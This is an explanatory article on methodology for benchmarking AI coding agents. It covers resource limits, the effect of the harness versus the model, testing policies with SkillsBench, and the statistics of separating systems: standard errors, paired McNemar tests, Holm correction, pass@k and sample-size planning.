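Wall-clock time includes everything that happens in a run: generating text, executing tools and waiting for the provider's servers. Wiedmann and colleagues chose a time limit because running code took up most of each run, and a token limit would not have restricted it. An agent can start a three-hour build with a command of a few tokens.

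Under a time limit, a model's score also depends on how quickly its provider's servers respond. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because responses slow down when traffic is heavy, but it has not measured the effect. It suggests running an evaluation at several times and on several days. A company that tests its own model can reserve machines, which outside evaluators can't easily do. *CheckerBench* stops the clock during recorded queues and maintenance pauses, but it still counts the time a model takes to respond, so a slow server remains a disadvantage.

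Token limits do not depend on server speed, but they are hard to compare across models because each model family divides text into tokens differently. Agents can also exceed them. *GateTruth* (2026) checks its limits only between steps, so a single long response or command can go well past the limit before the software stops the agent.

Prices complicate things further. The table shows totals for complete evaluations on the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard, where every system had the same eight-hour limit.

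| System | Tasks solved | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 58.2% | 1.5 billion | $3,300 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex | 58.2% | 1.5 billion | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 57.9% | 2.7 billion | $6,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in mini-swe-agent | 19.1% | 17.2 billion | $1,800 |

The two GPT models match in score and token use, but one costs more than five times as much. Gemini used over six times as many tokens as Fable but cost less than a third as much. A strict token limit would therefore hurt Gemini most, and a strict dollar limit would hurt Fable most. Dollars are the most useful unit for a buyer, but prices change, so an evaluator who reports costs should also publish the price list. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* recommends reporting the cost per attempt and per confirmed success.

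Some harnesses can't enforce every kind of limit. *SpecPath* (2026), which tests how agents cope with changing specifications, allowed 1,200 seconds per run in all its harnesses, but OpenHands, unlike the others, had no built-in way to enforce a hard cost limit.

For most coding benchmarks, setting a generous time limit and publishing token counts and costs avoids the worst of these problems. If a provider's servers take twice as long to respond one afternoon, a system with a 30-minute limit may time out on many of its runs. With an eight-hour limit, the same slowdown would usually make the runs longer without changing the score.

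## How can a model or a policy be compared apart from its harness?

Two systems with equal time and memory limits can still perform differently because of their models, their harnesses, or how well each model works with its harness. To tell these causes apart, evaluators have to decide what they are comparing and keep everything else the same.

### What to hold constant

Running two models in one harness shows which does better with that set of tools and prompts. Running two complete products, such as a Claude model in Claude Code and a GPT model in Codex, shows which would be more useful to a buyer. Running one model under two policies shows how much the difference in policy matters.

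| Control | Two models, one harness | Two complete products | One model, two policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task version and grader | Same | Same | Same |
| Task instruction | Same | Same | Same |
| Tools and system prompt | Same | Each product's own, with the same network access | Same, apart from the policy |
| Reasoning effort | Matched, or several levels for each | Each product's default, or the maximum for both | Same |
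| Sampling | Same, or each developer's recommended settings | Each product's default | Same |
| Context limit | Same | Each product's own | Same |
| Model snapshot | One dated version of each | One dated version of each, plus the product's version number | Same version from the same provider |
| Stopping rule | Same | Each product's own, within the same time limit | Same, unless the policy concerns stopping |

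Sampling settings control how randomly the model chooses words. The context limit is the most text the model can process at once, and a snapshot is one exact version of a model.

Reasoning effort is hard to match across models because it has no common unit. "High" may mean far more tokens for one model than for another. Setting both to the maximum doesn't guarantee that each performs at its best, either. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks and found that higher effort lowered accuracy in most of its comparisons. A safer method is to try several effort levels on separate practice tasks and use the best one for each model.

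Whether to give every model the same context limit depends on the purpose of the comparison. If a harness shortens the history once it reaches 200,000 tokens, a model that could read a million gets no benefit from its larger capacity. That is fair when comparing how well models work with the same information, but not when the larger capacity is part of what a buyer pays for.

Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without changing its name. Services such as OpenRouter, which pass requests on to several providers, may also serve copies with different numerical precision. An evaluator who tests the baseline on Monday and a new policy on Friday could therefore be running them on two slightly different models.

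As with cost limits, some harnesses can't enforce a limit on turns. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, capped two harnesses at 40 turns, but the third, OpenCode, had no such setting in their test software. Between 12% and 29% of OpenCode's runs went past 40 turns, depending on the model. A shared cap would still have been only roughly equal, because each harness defines a turn differently.

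### How much does the harness change the result?

The best evidence comes from studies that run every model in every harness. Dan and colleagues did this with three open-weight models on SWE-Bench Pro V2. Vats and Golev did it with two models on Terminal-Bench Pro, a separate set of terminal tasks. The research institute imec compared Claude Code, Codex and Pi in *Does your harness matter more than your model?* *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) tested six harnesses with three models small enough to run on a single GPU.

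| Study | Design | Gap between best and worst harness, per model | Largest cost ratio reported for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan and colleagues | 3 models × 3 harnesses, 642 tasks | 0.9, 1.7 and 7.5 points | 2 |
| Vats and Golev | 2 models × 3 harnesses, 50 tasks | 2 and 8 points | About 40 |
| imec | 2 models × 3 harnesses, 64 tasks | 1.6 and 7.8 points | 2 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 3 models × 6 harnesses, 100 tasks | 28, 37 and 44 points | 18, leaving out one harness |

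Cost here means tokens per solved task, except for imec, which reports the price of renting the hardware.

The small gaps in the first study are partly a ceiling effect, because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved about 96% or more of the tasks in every harness. Among the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 under Pi and 32 under OpenCode, a gap of 22 points. But GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 of them in all three harnesses, so some models seem less sensitive to the harness than others.

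The gaps in *Pairing Matters* are much larger, partly because of how the harnesses were set up. Two of the six harnesses, Agentless and AutoCodeRover, ran without their usual stage for testing patches, and they account for most of the lowest scores. Without them, GLM-4.7-Flash's gap shrinks from 28 points to 9, but Qwen3-Coder-Next still ranges from 22% in SWE-agent to 63% in OpenHands. Zhao and colleagues found that in 95% of its failures in SWE-agent, Qwen3-Coder-Next looped without progress or used up its budget. The harnesses had different limits, some of which were adjusted during the study, so a more generous limit might have raised the 22% score. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, extra time removed most of the gap between Codex and Terminus-2.

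A harness's score also depends on its adapter, the code that links it to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a study by Zheng and colleagues in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. A harness may therefore score badly just because less work went into its adapter.

Leaderboards can't settle the question because their entries differ in too many ways. Gorinova and colleagues point to gaps of 20 points or more between Terminal-Bench entries that all use Claude Opus 4.6, but different teams submitted those entries with their own settings. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published SWE-bench scores, which range from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 73.2% to 77.6% for "Claude Opus 4/4.5". The second range is narrower, which suggests that harnesses matter less for stronger models, but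 it combines two models, and nobody ran these harnesses under the same conditions.

More elaborate harnesses are not reliably better. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) ran four models on 58 chains of coding tasks in Codex, OpenHands and Pi, and compared each result with the same model's score in the much simpler mini-swe-agent. None of the three harnesses raised any model's pass@1, and five of the 12 differences were clearly negative. Some of the losses have mundane causes, such as four chains under Pi that stalled in a single command for more than two hours.

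### Is the 40-fold difference in tokens real?

All four comparisons in the table show that a harness can change the resources used per solved task even when it hardly changes the pass rate. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task under Pi and 2.6 million under mini-swe-agent, with pass rates of 96.0% and 97.5% respectively. In imec's test, running GLM-5.3-Flash on 64 tasks cost about $23 under Codex and $45 under either Claude Code or Pi, and the number of solved tasks differed by at most one.

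Pi's figures in that test are somewhat flattering. One or two agents at a time got stuck in a loop until the evaluation software stopped them after four hours, and imec left the affected runs out of the figures, although a user would have had to pay for them.

The 40-fold difference reported by Vats and Golev needs more caution. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode about 1.15 million. These figures rightly include the tokens from failed runs, because a user pays for those too. But given Goose's pass rate and its average of 18 turns, its figure works out at about 750 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. 750 tokens is very little for a harness that normally has to send the model its instructions and the conversation so far at every turn.

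The totals came from the harnesses' own reports, and Goose's report doesn't break down what its total includes. Vats and Golev acknowledge that different ways of counting may explain part of the gap. If Goose's total leaves out text that Goose sent repeatedly, the true ratio could be far below 40.

Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by sending every request through one program that counted the tokens. Without Agentless, which makes only about four requests per task, the harness that used the most tokens per solved task still used 9 to 18 times as many as the one that used the fewest with the same model. Evaluators who want to compare token use should count tokens at a point that all the harnesses share.

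The pass rates from the 50-task study are also uncertain. The results table gives MiniMax M2.5 38% in Goose and 46% in OpenCode, but the breakdown of failures lists 17 and 22 solved tasks, or 34% and 44%. The largest gap between harnesses could be 10 points instead of 8. With so few tasks, either gap is weak evidence that one harness is better.

### How a new harness "solved" CORE-Bench

In late 2025, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard published results for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard, 45 tasks in which agents reproduce published research. The model scored 42% in CORE-Agent, a harness made for this benchmark, and 33% in a general-purpose harness, according to the leaderboard's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. The following week, the researcher Nicholas Carlini reported much better results with Claude Code. The leaderboard's *Claude Code* page lists 78% for the same model. After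 checking Carlini's results and correcting some grading errors by hand, the leaderboard's team announced that *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

The model's first score badly understated its ability, but the harness may not explain the whole gain. Nadgir and colleagues later repaired the benchmark and retested Opus 4.5, which scored 82.1% in CORE-Agent and 89.7% in Claude Code. The gap between the two harnesses fell from almost 36 points to less than 8. These gaps aren't strictly comparable, because the task set had changed and the model used extended reasoning only in Claude Code. Still, faults in the original tasks probably lowered the model's score more in one harness than in the other.

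Nadgir and colleagues also ran newer models on the repaired set, which has 39 tasks.

| Harness | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 100% | 51.3% |
| OpenCode | 82.1% | 84.6% |
| The model developer's own (Claude Code or Codex) | 92.3% | 94.9% |

Opus leads by 49 points in CORE-Agent, and GPT-5.4 leads by one task in the other two rows. The reasoning settings varied somewhat between rows, but GPT-5.4 had the same setting in CORE-Agent and Codex, where its scores are almost 44 points apart.

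One possible reason, judging from the run records, is that GPT-5.4 took its answer from an image of a chart in 56% of runs in CORE-Agent, compared with 1% in Codex. It often did this after giving up on running the paper's code properly, and these answers were right only about half the time. Agents in CORE-Agent were also more likely to rewrite broken code from scratch, which succeeded less often than fixing the cause of the error. Opus 4.6 also read answers from images in 31% of its CORE-Agent runs, yet it solved every task. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the effects of model and harness "are not cleanly separable".

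### A common harness or each model's own?

Testing two models in the same harness removes an obvious difference between their tests, but for a long time such comparisons were rare. Kapoor and colleagues looked at earlier work on their nine benchmarks and found only two on which anyone had tested four or more of their selected models in the same harness.

A common harness may suit one model better than another. Devstral-Small's developers built it together with the makers of OpenHands. In *Pairing Matters*, it beat GLM-4.7-Flash by 54% to 42% in OpenHands but lost by 44% to 51% in OpenCode. A simple harness isn't necessarily neutral either, since Devstral scored only 22% in mini-swe-agent. Compatibility faults can also be mistaken for a model's lack of ability. Kapoor and colleagues describe how several harnesses broke when OpenAI removed a setting they relied on from the interface to its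 o3 and o4-mini models.

A native harness, one made by the model's developer, usually avoids such faults. Many customers also use it, so it is the natural choice for comparing products. But the score then depends on the harness as well as the model. According to the newsletter writer msukhareva, Kimi K3 scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in its maker's Kimi Code harness and 85.0% when Artificial Analysis ran it in a different one. A gap of that size between two models in their native harnesses is weak evidence that one model is better.

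Native harnesses don't always win. In SkillsBench, GPT-5.5 solved 51.5% of tasks in OpenHands and 46.8% in OpenAI's own Codex, without any added skills.

Even comparisons of products need some controls. Artificial Analysis lists each combination of harness, model and settings as a separate row. To compare harnesses, it runs GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6 Luna in each one at maximum reasoning effort. It uses the default settings unless the developer of the harness or of GLM publishes better ones for that model. It also hosts GLM itself, which keeps the snapshot fixed. The exception is Devin, whose maker, Cognition, chooses the servers for both models, so a difference between Devin and another harness could come partly from the servers.

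The best way to compare two models is to run both in at least two common harnesses, then each in its native harness. If one model leads in every comparison, the claim that it is better is well supported. If the order changes, as it does for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the evaluator should report results for each combination of model and harness and not name a better model. This costs several times as much as a single comparison, so a team with little money may have to settle for claiming that one model is better in one harness.

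### Testing a policy: the SkillsBench example

Policies are easier to isolate than models, because the model and harness can stay the same. SkillsBench tests the policy of giving an agent skills, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts or examples. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, three times with the skills and three times without. The skills were in the agent's container, and the task instruction didn't mention them.

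With skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 points. All 18 systems improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. On the 16 software engineering tasks, the pass rate rose less than average, from 37.6% to 49.2%. Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, for example because a skill prescribed a needlessly heavy procedure.

Because each system attempted the same tasks in both conditions, differences between models or tasks can't explain the gain. It is less clear whether the gain came from the skills' content or from the extra text they add to the agent's context. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control with irrelevant text of the same length. They did test skills that the agents had written for themselves, which lowered scores by 8 to 12 points. Extra text alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gain, but writing the skills also took up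 some of the agents' effort, so this is not a clean control.

The choice of tasks probably makes the average gain too large. Reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. This is sensible for a benchmark meant to compare skills, but it removes many of the tasks on which skills do nothing. The 16.6-point average gain is therefore a poor forecast of what a company would gain by adding skills to its everyday work.

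The treatment of timeouts could also favor skills. The paper counts some timeouts as failures, whereas BenchFlow, which maintains the benchmark, computes official scores only from runs that did not time out. If a skill's heavy procedure makes an agent run out of time, the official score does not reflect the harm.

The result also depends on how the agent receives the skills. In *SkillsBench Review*, evaluatingevals praises the paired design but argues that the benchmark provides little evidence about how people develop and use skills in practice. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested more realistic conditions. When agents could choose which skills to read, Claude read all the relevant ones in only 49% of runs, and this fell to 31% when the folder also contained irrelevant skills. Performance also dropped, and when agents had to search a collection of 34,000 skills that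 didn't include the ones written for the task, they did little better than with no skills.

In *SkillFlow* (2025), a system that searches for suitable skills gave no significant gain on 88 Terminal-Bench tasks. The pass rate was 34.8% without skills and 31.8% with them. A policy of "add skills" is therefore too vague to test. Its description has to state which skills the agent gets, how it finds them, and whether it must read them.

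### A two-by-two experiment

The SkillsBench results include two models in the same harness, OpenHands, whose order depends on the policy.

| Model | No skills | With skills | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.1% | 48.2% | 7.1 |
| GLM minus Gemini | −8.4 | +10.2 | 18.6 |

The number in the bottom right corner is the interaction, which is how much more one model gains from the policy than the other. If A₀ and A₁ are model A's pass rates without and with the policy, and B₀ and B₁ are model B's, then:

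interaction = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

If the interaction is close to zero, one number for the policy's effect and one for the gap between the models describe the results well. Here they would be misleading, because GLM leads by only 0.9 points averaged over both conditions but clearly loses without skills and clearly wins with them.

A small team could run its own version to test, say, a file of advice on finding and checking bugs. With 50 tasks, two models, two policies and three repeats, the team would need 600 runs.

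1. **Fix the controls.** Choose one harness that works properly with both models and set every row of the first table in advance. Give the baseline a file of the same length with text unrelated to debugging, so that both conditions add the same amount to the context. Irrelevant text can distract an agent, so it is worth running a few tasks with no file as well.
2. **Tune equally.** Give each of the four combinations the same number of practice runs and the same hours of work, on tasks that are not among the 50. If the team wrote the advice while watching only model A fail, a larger gain for A might reflect that extra attention. After this step, nobody changes the prompts or settings.
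3. **Interleave the runs.** For each task and repeat, start all four combinations close together and in random order. If a provider slows down in the afternoon or replaces a model overnight, the change then affects both policies about equally. If the team finished all the baseline runs first, it could mistake the change for an effect of the advice.
4. **Treat missing runs alike.** Apply one rule to all four combinations, and keep every run in the group where it was planned, even if the agent never opened the file.
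5. **Look at the repeats before the effects.** The three repeats of each combination show how much a score moves when nothing has changed.

Repeating runs with identical settings prevents the common mistake of attributing random variation to the harness. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), which used 15 customer service tasks, changing the harness moved one model's score by up to four tasks. But when the same model was rerun in the same harness with the same settings, its score rose from 73.3% to 86.7%, a change of two tasks. Without that rerun, an evaluator might have mistaken a two-task difference between harnesses for a real effect. The interaction between model and harness is even harder to measure than a single gap because it combines the random errors of four scores.

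A high starting score can also create an apparent interaction. A model that already solves 95% of the tasks can gain at most five percentage points. Li and colleagues therefore also report the gain as a share of the tasks that were still unsolved. On this measure GLM gained 38% and Gemini 12%, so the difference between them isn't a ceiling effect.

The experiment covers only one harness, and a policy's effect can depend on the harness. With skills, Claude Opus 4.7's score rose from 43.0% to 61.2% in Claude Code, but only from 42.1% to 53.1% in OpenHands. A team that plans to use its advice file in several harnesses should repeat the experiment in at least one other harness.

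## How many tasks and runs does it take to separate two systems?

Two equally good systems will rarely get the same score, even under identical conditions. Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks, since some other tasks of the same kind would have suited one system better. The rest comes from chance differences between runs. An agent's fix for the login bug may reject missing passwords in one run but not in the next.

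Most readers want to know how a system will do on similar work, so they have to allow for uncertainty from both the choice of tasks and the variation between runs. A team that cares only about the tasks in its own test suite can ignore the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

### The error of one score

The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from what the system would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. If a system attempts each of n tasks once and passes a share p of them:

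standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of an 80% score on 500 tasks is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 3.5 points, either way, so it runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. On the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, the interval around the same score would extend almost 10 points either way.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the error into two parts. Let T be the variance of the system's true pass rate from task to task, R the average variance between runs of the same task, and K the number of runs per task. Then:

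(standard error)² = (T + R/K)/n

Repeating runs shrinks only the R part. Adding tasks shrinks both.

Repeated runs of the same task also shouldn't be treated as independent. Suppose a system passes 80 of 100 tasks and gets the same result in all five runs of each. Treating the 500 runs as independent gives an interval of ±3.5 points, but the four extra runs of each task added no information, so the correct interval is ±7.8. Averaging the runs of each task first, then computing the standard error from the 100 averages, avoids this error. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, skipping this step makes the intervals about half as wide as they should be.

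Tasks can come in groups too. A model that knows one project well may do well on all of that project's tasks. In reading tests where many questions share a passage, Miller found that accounting for the groups made the standard error up to three times larger. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) gives every repository in SWE-bench Verified equal weight. One Claude Opus 4.5 entry then scores 76.8%, with an interval from 69.0% to 83.3%, and most of the 45 pairs in the top ten have no clear winner.

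### How much do identical runs vary?

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) directly measured how much results vary by chance from run to run. They ran three models in two harnesses on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. They repeated each of these 12 configurations ten times, for 60,000 runs in total.

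Within each configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, and is a better measure of spread because it does not tend to grow with the number of repeats. An improvement of two or three points between two single runs could therefore be luck.

Runs can differ even at temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most likely next token. Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym harness still scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2% at that setting. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests can change one token, and everything after it may then change as well. In two runs on a Django task, the model wrote the same 93 tokens, then chose to "search for" a class in one run and to "check" the source code in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while in the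 second it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

Lowering the temperature can also change what the score measures. DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness when the temperature dropped from 1 to 0. Miller advises against lowering it because this can move variation from R to T, where repeats can't reduce it. For example, a task that a model solves 60% of the time may become one it always solves, and a task it solves 40% of the time may become one it never solves.

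In the same data, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The standard error of one run on 500 tasks at that level is 2.1 points, so random variation between runs accounts for about half of the variance. Averaging ten runs narrows the 95% interval from ±4.2 points to ±3.1, and even an unlimited number of runs would only narrow it to ±2.9.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of interval for seven models. Each model attempted 100 tasks five times, and the grader gave partial credit. Intervals that allow for the choice of tasks range from ±3.3 to ±5.5 points, while those that cover only run-to-run variation range from ±0.4 to ±1.9 points.

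Readers therefore need to know whether a leaderboard's error bars cover only run-to-run variation or also the choice of tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticizes Terminal-Bench for using run-to-run variation alone. Terminal-Bench 2.1 lists GPT-5.5 in Codex at 83.4% ± 2.2 and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code at 83.1% ± 2.0. If the ±2.2 is a 95% interval that covers only run-to-run variation, allowing for the choice of the 89 tasks would widen it to about ±6.4. GPT-5.5's lead of 0.3 points amounts to roughly one more successful run out of 445.

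### Comparing two systems on the same tasks

If two systems attempt the same tasks, an unusually hard selection lowers both scores, so part of the error cancels out in the difference between them. A paired comparison uses this by comparing the two systems' results on each task. The table, reconstructed from the results of Dan and colleagues, shows how GLM-5.3 did on the 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2 in two harnesses.

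| | Solved in Pi | Not solved in Pi |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved in mini-swe-agent** | 599 | 15 |
| **Not solved in mini-swe-agent** | 21 | 7 |

Only the 36 tasks with different results help to separate the harnesses. The difference is (15 − 21)/642, or −0.9 percentage points for mini-swe-agent. Its standard error is close to √(15 + 21)/642, or 0.93 points, which gives a 95% interval from −2.8 to +0.9. McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.41, the probability that 36 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 15 to 21, so these results are no evidence that either harness is better.

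These results don't prove that the harnesses are equal, either, because Pi could still be up to 2.8 points better. A team that doesn't care about gaps under three points can treat the two as interchangeable for this model, but a team that cares about a one-point gap can't. Inkling did clearly better in mini-swe-agent. It solved 64 tasks only there and 27 only in Pi, a difference of 5.8 points (interval 2.9 to 8.6).

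Readers who check whether two error bars overlap can miss real differences. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5% ± 3.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 40.0% ± 4.3. The bars overlap, but the paired interval for the difference runs from +1.6 to +10.5 points and excludes zero.

Pairing and repeats work especially well together. Wang estimates the smallest gap between two typical models that would be statistically significant on HumanEval, which has 164 short problems.

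| Method | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run per problem | 11 points |
| Unpaired, average of many runs | 8 points |
| Paired, one run per problem | 8 points |
| Paired, average of many runs | 2 to 4 points |

Comparing two models on the same tasks removes the variation in scores that comes from task difficulty they share. Most of the remaining variation is random differences from run to run, which averaging reduces, so repeated runs improve the precision of a comparison more than that of a single model's score.

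Pairing helps more when the two systems tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra lead ExpertCrowd-SWE with 67.3% and 63.7%, but they often succeed on different tasks. Pairing therefore narrows the interval for their 3.6-point difference only from about ±7.2 points to ±5.6, and it is still uncertain which system is better.

None of these intervals covers missing runs, or a slow server or tight memory limit that affects a whole batch of runs at once.

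### What variance shares do not mean

Dan and colleagues also divided the variance in the results of three models in three harnesses. The task accounts for 31.7% of it, the model for 2.65%, the harness for 0.29%, and the interaction between model and harness for 0.36%. The remaining 65.0% is residual variance.

The harness can matter even though its share of the variance is small. These are shares of the variance in single runs, each of which either passes or fails, and even an important difference between systems explains little of that variance. If one system solves 50% of the tasks and another 60%, that difference accounts for only 1% of the variance. The harness's 0.29% corresponds to average scores of 92.2% in Pi, 94.3% in mini-swe-agent and 95.2% in OpenCode. It also averages over Inkling, which is sensitive to the harness, and two models that are much less so.

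The residual mixes luck with consistent differences in how each combination handles particular tasks. Each combination attempted each task once, so we can't tell without repeated runs whether Kimi K3 in Pi was unlucky on a task or would fail it every time. The shares also depend on which systems took part. Adding a very weak model would raise the share attributed to models without changing how much any harness helps.

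### Can leaderboards tell neighbors apart?

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied McNemar's test to the top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified and found no significant difference between any two entries adjacent in the ranking (29 pairs). The two entries in a typical pair had different results on 61 tasks. With that many differences, a lead must be about 15 tasks (1.96 × √61), or three percentage points, to be significant. The typical lead was one task. The top two entries each solved 396 of the 500 tasks, including 18 that the other did not.

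Terminal-Bench 2.0 has the same problem. Among 26 agents on its public leaderboard, 24 of the 25 pairs with adjacent ranks don't differ significantly once the calculation accounts for the choice of tasks. Agents further apart are easier to separate, and about three quarters of all 325 pairs differ significantly. On the 74 tasks of version 3.0, the reported scores are 34.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and 33.8% for Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, a difference of less than half a task.

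More tasks would help, but only if they produce disagreements that favor one system. Liu and colleagues estimate that separating a typical pair of neighbors near the top of SWE-bench Verified would take about 26,000 tasks like the present ones. If two systems disagreed on 11% of tasks and one of them solved 60% of those, about 900 tasks would be enough for a significant result. Removing the tasks that the leading systems all solve or all fail doesn't help, because the paired test already ignores them. It widens the spread of scores among the top 30 from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but the test still separates no neighbors.

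Some evaluators publish tiers instead of ranks. Liu and colleagues start a new tier whenever an entry is significantly worse than the leader of the current one, which divides the top 30 into tiers of 8, 12 and 10. A stricter significance rule gives two tiers, of 19 and 11, so the boundaries are partly arbitrary. Two entries in the same tier aren't necessarily equal.

Another option is to give each system a range of plausible ranks. In *SWE-Duel*'s tournament, GPT-5.5 in Codex came first, with a 95% range from first to fifth. Six of the 11 systems had ranges that included first place. A range is harder to misread than a tier because it shows how uncertain each system's rank is.

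### Many comparisons

A test at the usual 5% level will show a statistically significant difference between two equal systems one time in 20. An evaluator who makes 20 independent comparisons of equal systems has a 64% chance of at least one false finding (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Holm's method corrects for testing many pairs at once. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first adjusted value above 0.05. Of the 435 pairs among the top 30 systems on SWE-bench Verified, 194 differ significantly before this correction and 41 after it. The other 153 differences may still be real, but the evidence for them is weaker.

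The correction would also change a result in the harness comparison by Dan and colleagues. Kimi K3 solved 17 tasks only in OpenCode and six only in Pi, which gives a p-value of 0.03. This was the third-smallest p-value among nine comparisons, so Holm's method multiplies it by seven, raising it above 0.2.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, which suits a first search for promising differences. The software library *evalci* (2026) offers both methods and applies them to every pair of models, so that a user can't correct only for the comparisons that looked interesting. The same principle applies to policies, so a team that tries 12 prompts and reports the best one has 12 comparisons to correct for.

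### At least once, every time, or the best run

Repeated runs also allow evaluators to estimate pass@k (at least one success in k runs) and pass^k (success in all k). Suppose a system attempts a task m times and succeeds c times, and write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. The estimates for that task are:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k)

The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. For a task with four runs and two successes, there are six possible pairs of runs. One pair contains two failures, so pass@2 is 5/6, or 83%. One pair contains two successes, so pass^2 is 1/6, or 17%. Calculating pass@2 directly from the observed success rate of 50%, as 1 − 0.5², gives 75%. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the formula above because this shortcut gives results that are too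 low on average.

An agent's average score can stay steady across runs while its results on individual tasks change a lot. In *SWE-agent* (2024), six runs of GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite all scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, but the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks in at least one run.

The measures can also rank systems differently. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once in five runs on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, and Opus on only nine. For a user who needs a single attempt to be right, the relevant measure is pass@1, where Opus leads with full credit in 26.6% of runs to Astra's 23.4%, although Vrdoljak and colleagues suggest that Astra's consistency would suit such a user. Pass^5 matters more for a job that has to succeed every night, but Astra's lead on that measure is uncertain. Both models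 had perfect results on four of the same tasks, which leaves 11 tasks where only Astra did and five where only Opus did (p = 0.21).

Pass@k describes what a user would get only if someone can recognize the successful run. Chen and colleagues generated 100 solutions per problem with their Codex-S model. Codex-S solved 77.5% of the problems when the benchmark's own tests picked the solution. It solved 44.5% when the researchers picked the solution the model had given the highest average probability, not much more than the 37.7% it solved with one attempt.

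Evaluators should never compare one system's best run with another's average. Counting only the best of five runs on each task would raise Claude Fable 5.1's score on ExpertCrowd-SWE from 46.5% to 66.7%, putting it above Astra's average of 63.7% even though its own average is 17 points lower. Choosing the best complete run of a benchmark has a smaller effect but is harder to notice. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, the best of five will average about 1.7 points above the system's true average on those tasks.

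### Planning the size of a comparison

Before running anything, a team should decide on the smallest gap that would change its decision. Call this gap δ. Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks needed to detect it 80% of the time, with a test at the 5% level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D + R<sub>A</sub>/K + R<sub>B</sub>/K)/δ²

D is the variance across tasks of the true difference between the two systems, and R<sub>A</sub> and R<sub>B</sub> are their run-to-run variances. The 0.84 gives the comparison an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of size δ. Without it, the chance would be about 50%. Miller's formula applies to paired comparisons because D accounts for the difficulty that the systems share, although Kotawala (2026) calls it unpaired in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*.

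The table uses it for two similar systems that each pass about 80% of the tasks, with D = 0.06 and R = 0.05 for both. These values are only illustrative, but they fit Wang's rule of thumb that, with one run per task, the difference between two systems' scores has about the same standard error as a single score.

| Tasks | One run each | Five runs each | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 13.8 points | 9.8 points | 8.4 points |
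| 100 | 11.2 points | 7.9 points | 6.9 points |
| 500 | 5.0 points | 3.5 points | 3.1 points |
| 2,000 | 2.5 points | 1.8 points | 1.5 points |

For the same number of runs, a team can detect smaller gaps between systems by adding new tasks than by repeating the same ones. With 500 runs per system, the smallest detectable gap is 5.0 points on 500 tasks, compared with 7.9 points on 100 tasks run five times each. Repeats make sense when good tasks are scarce, which is common, or when the team also wants to know how consistent the systems are. Most of the benefit of repeats comes from the first five.

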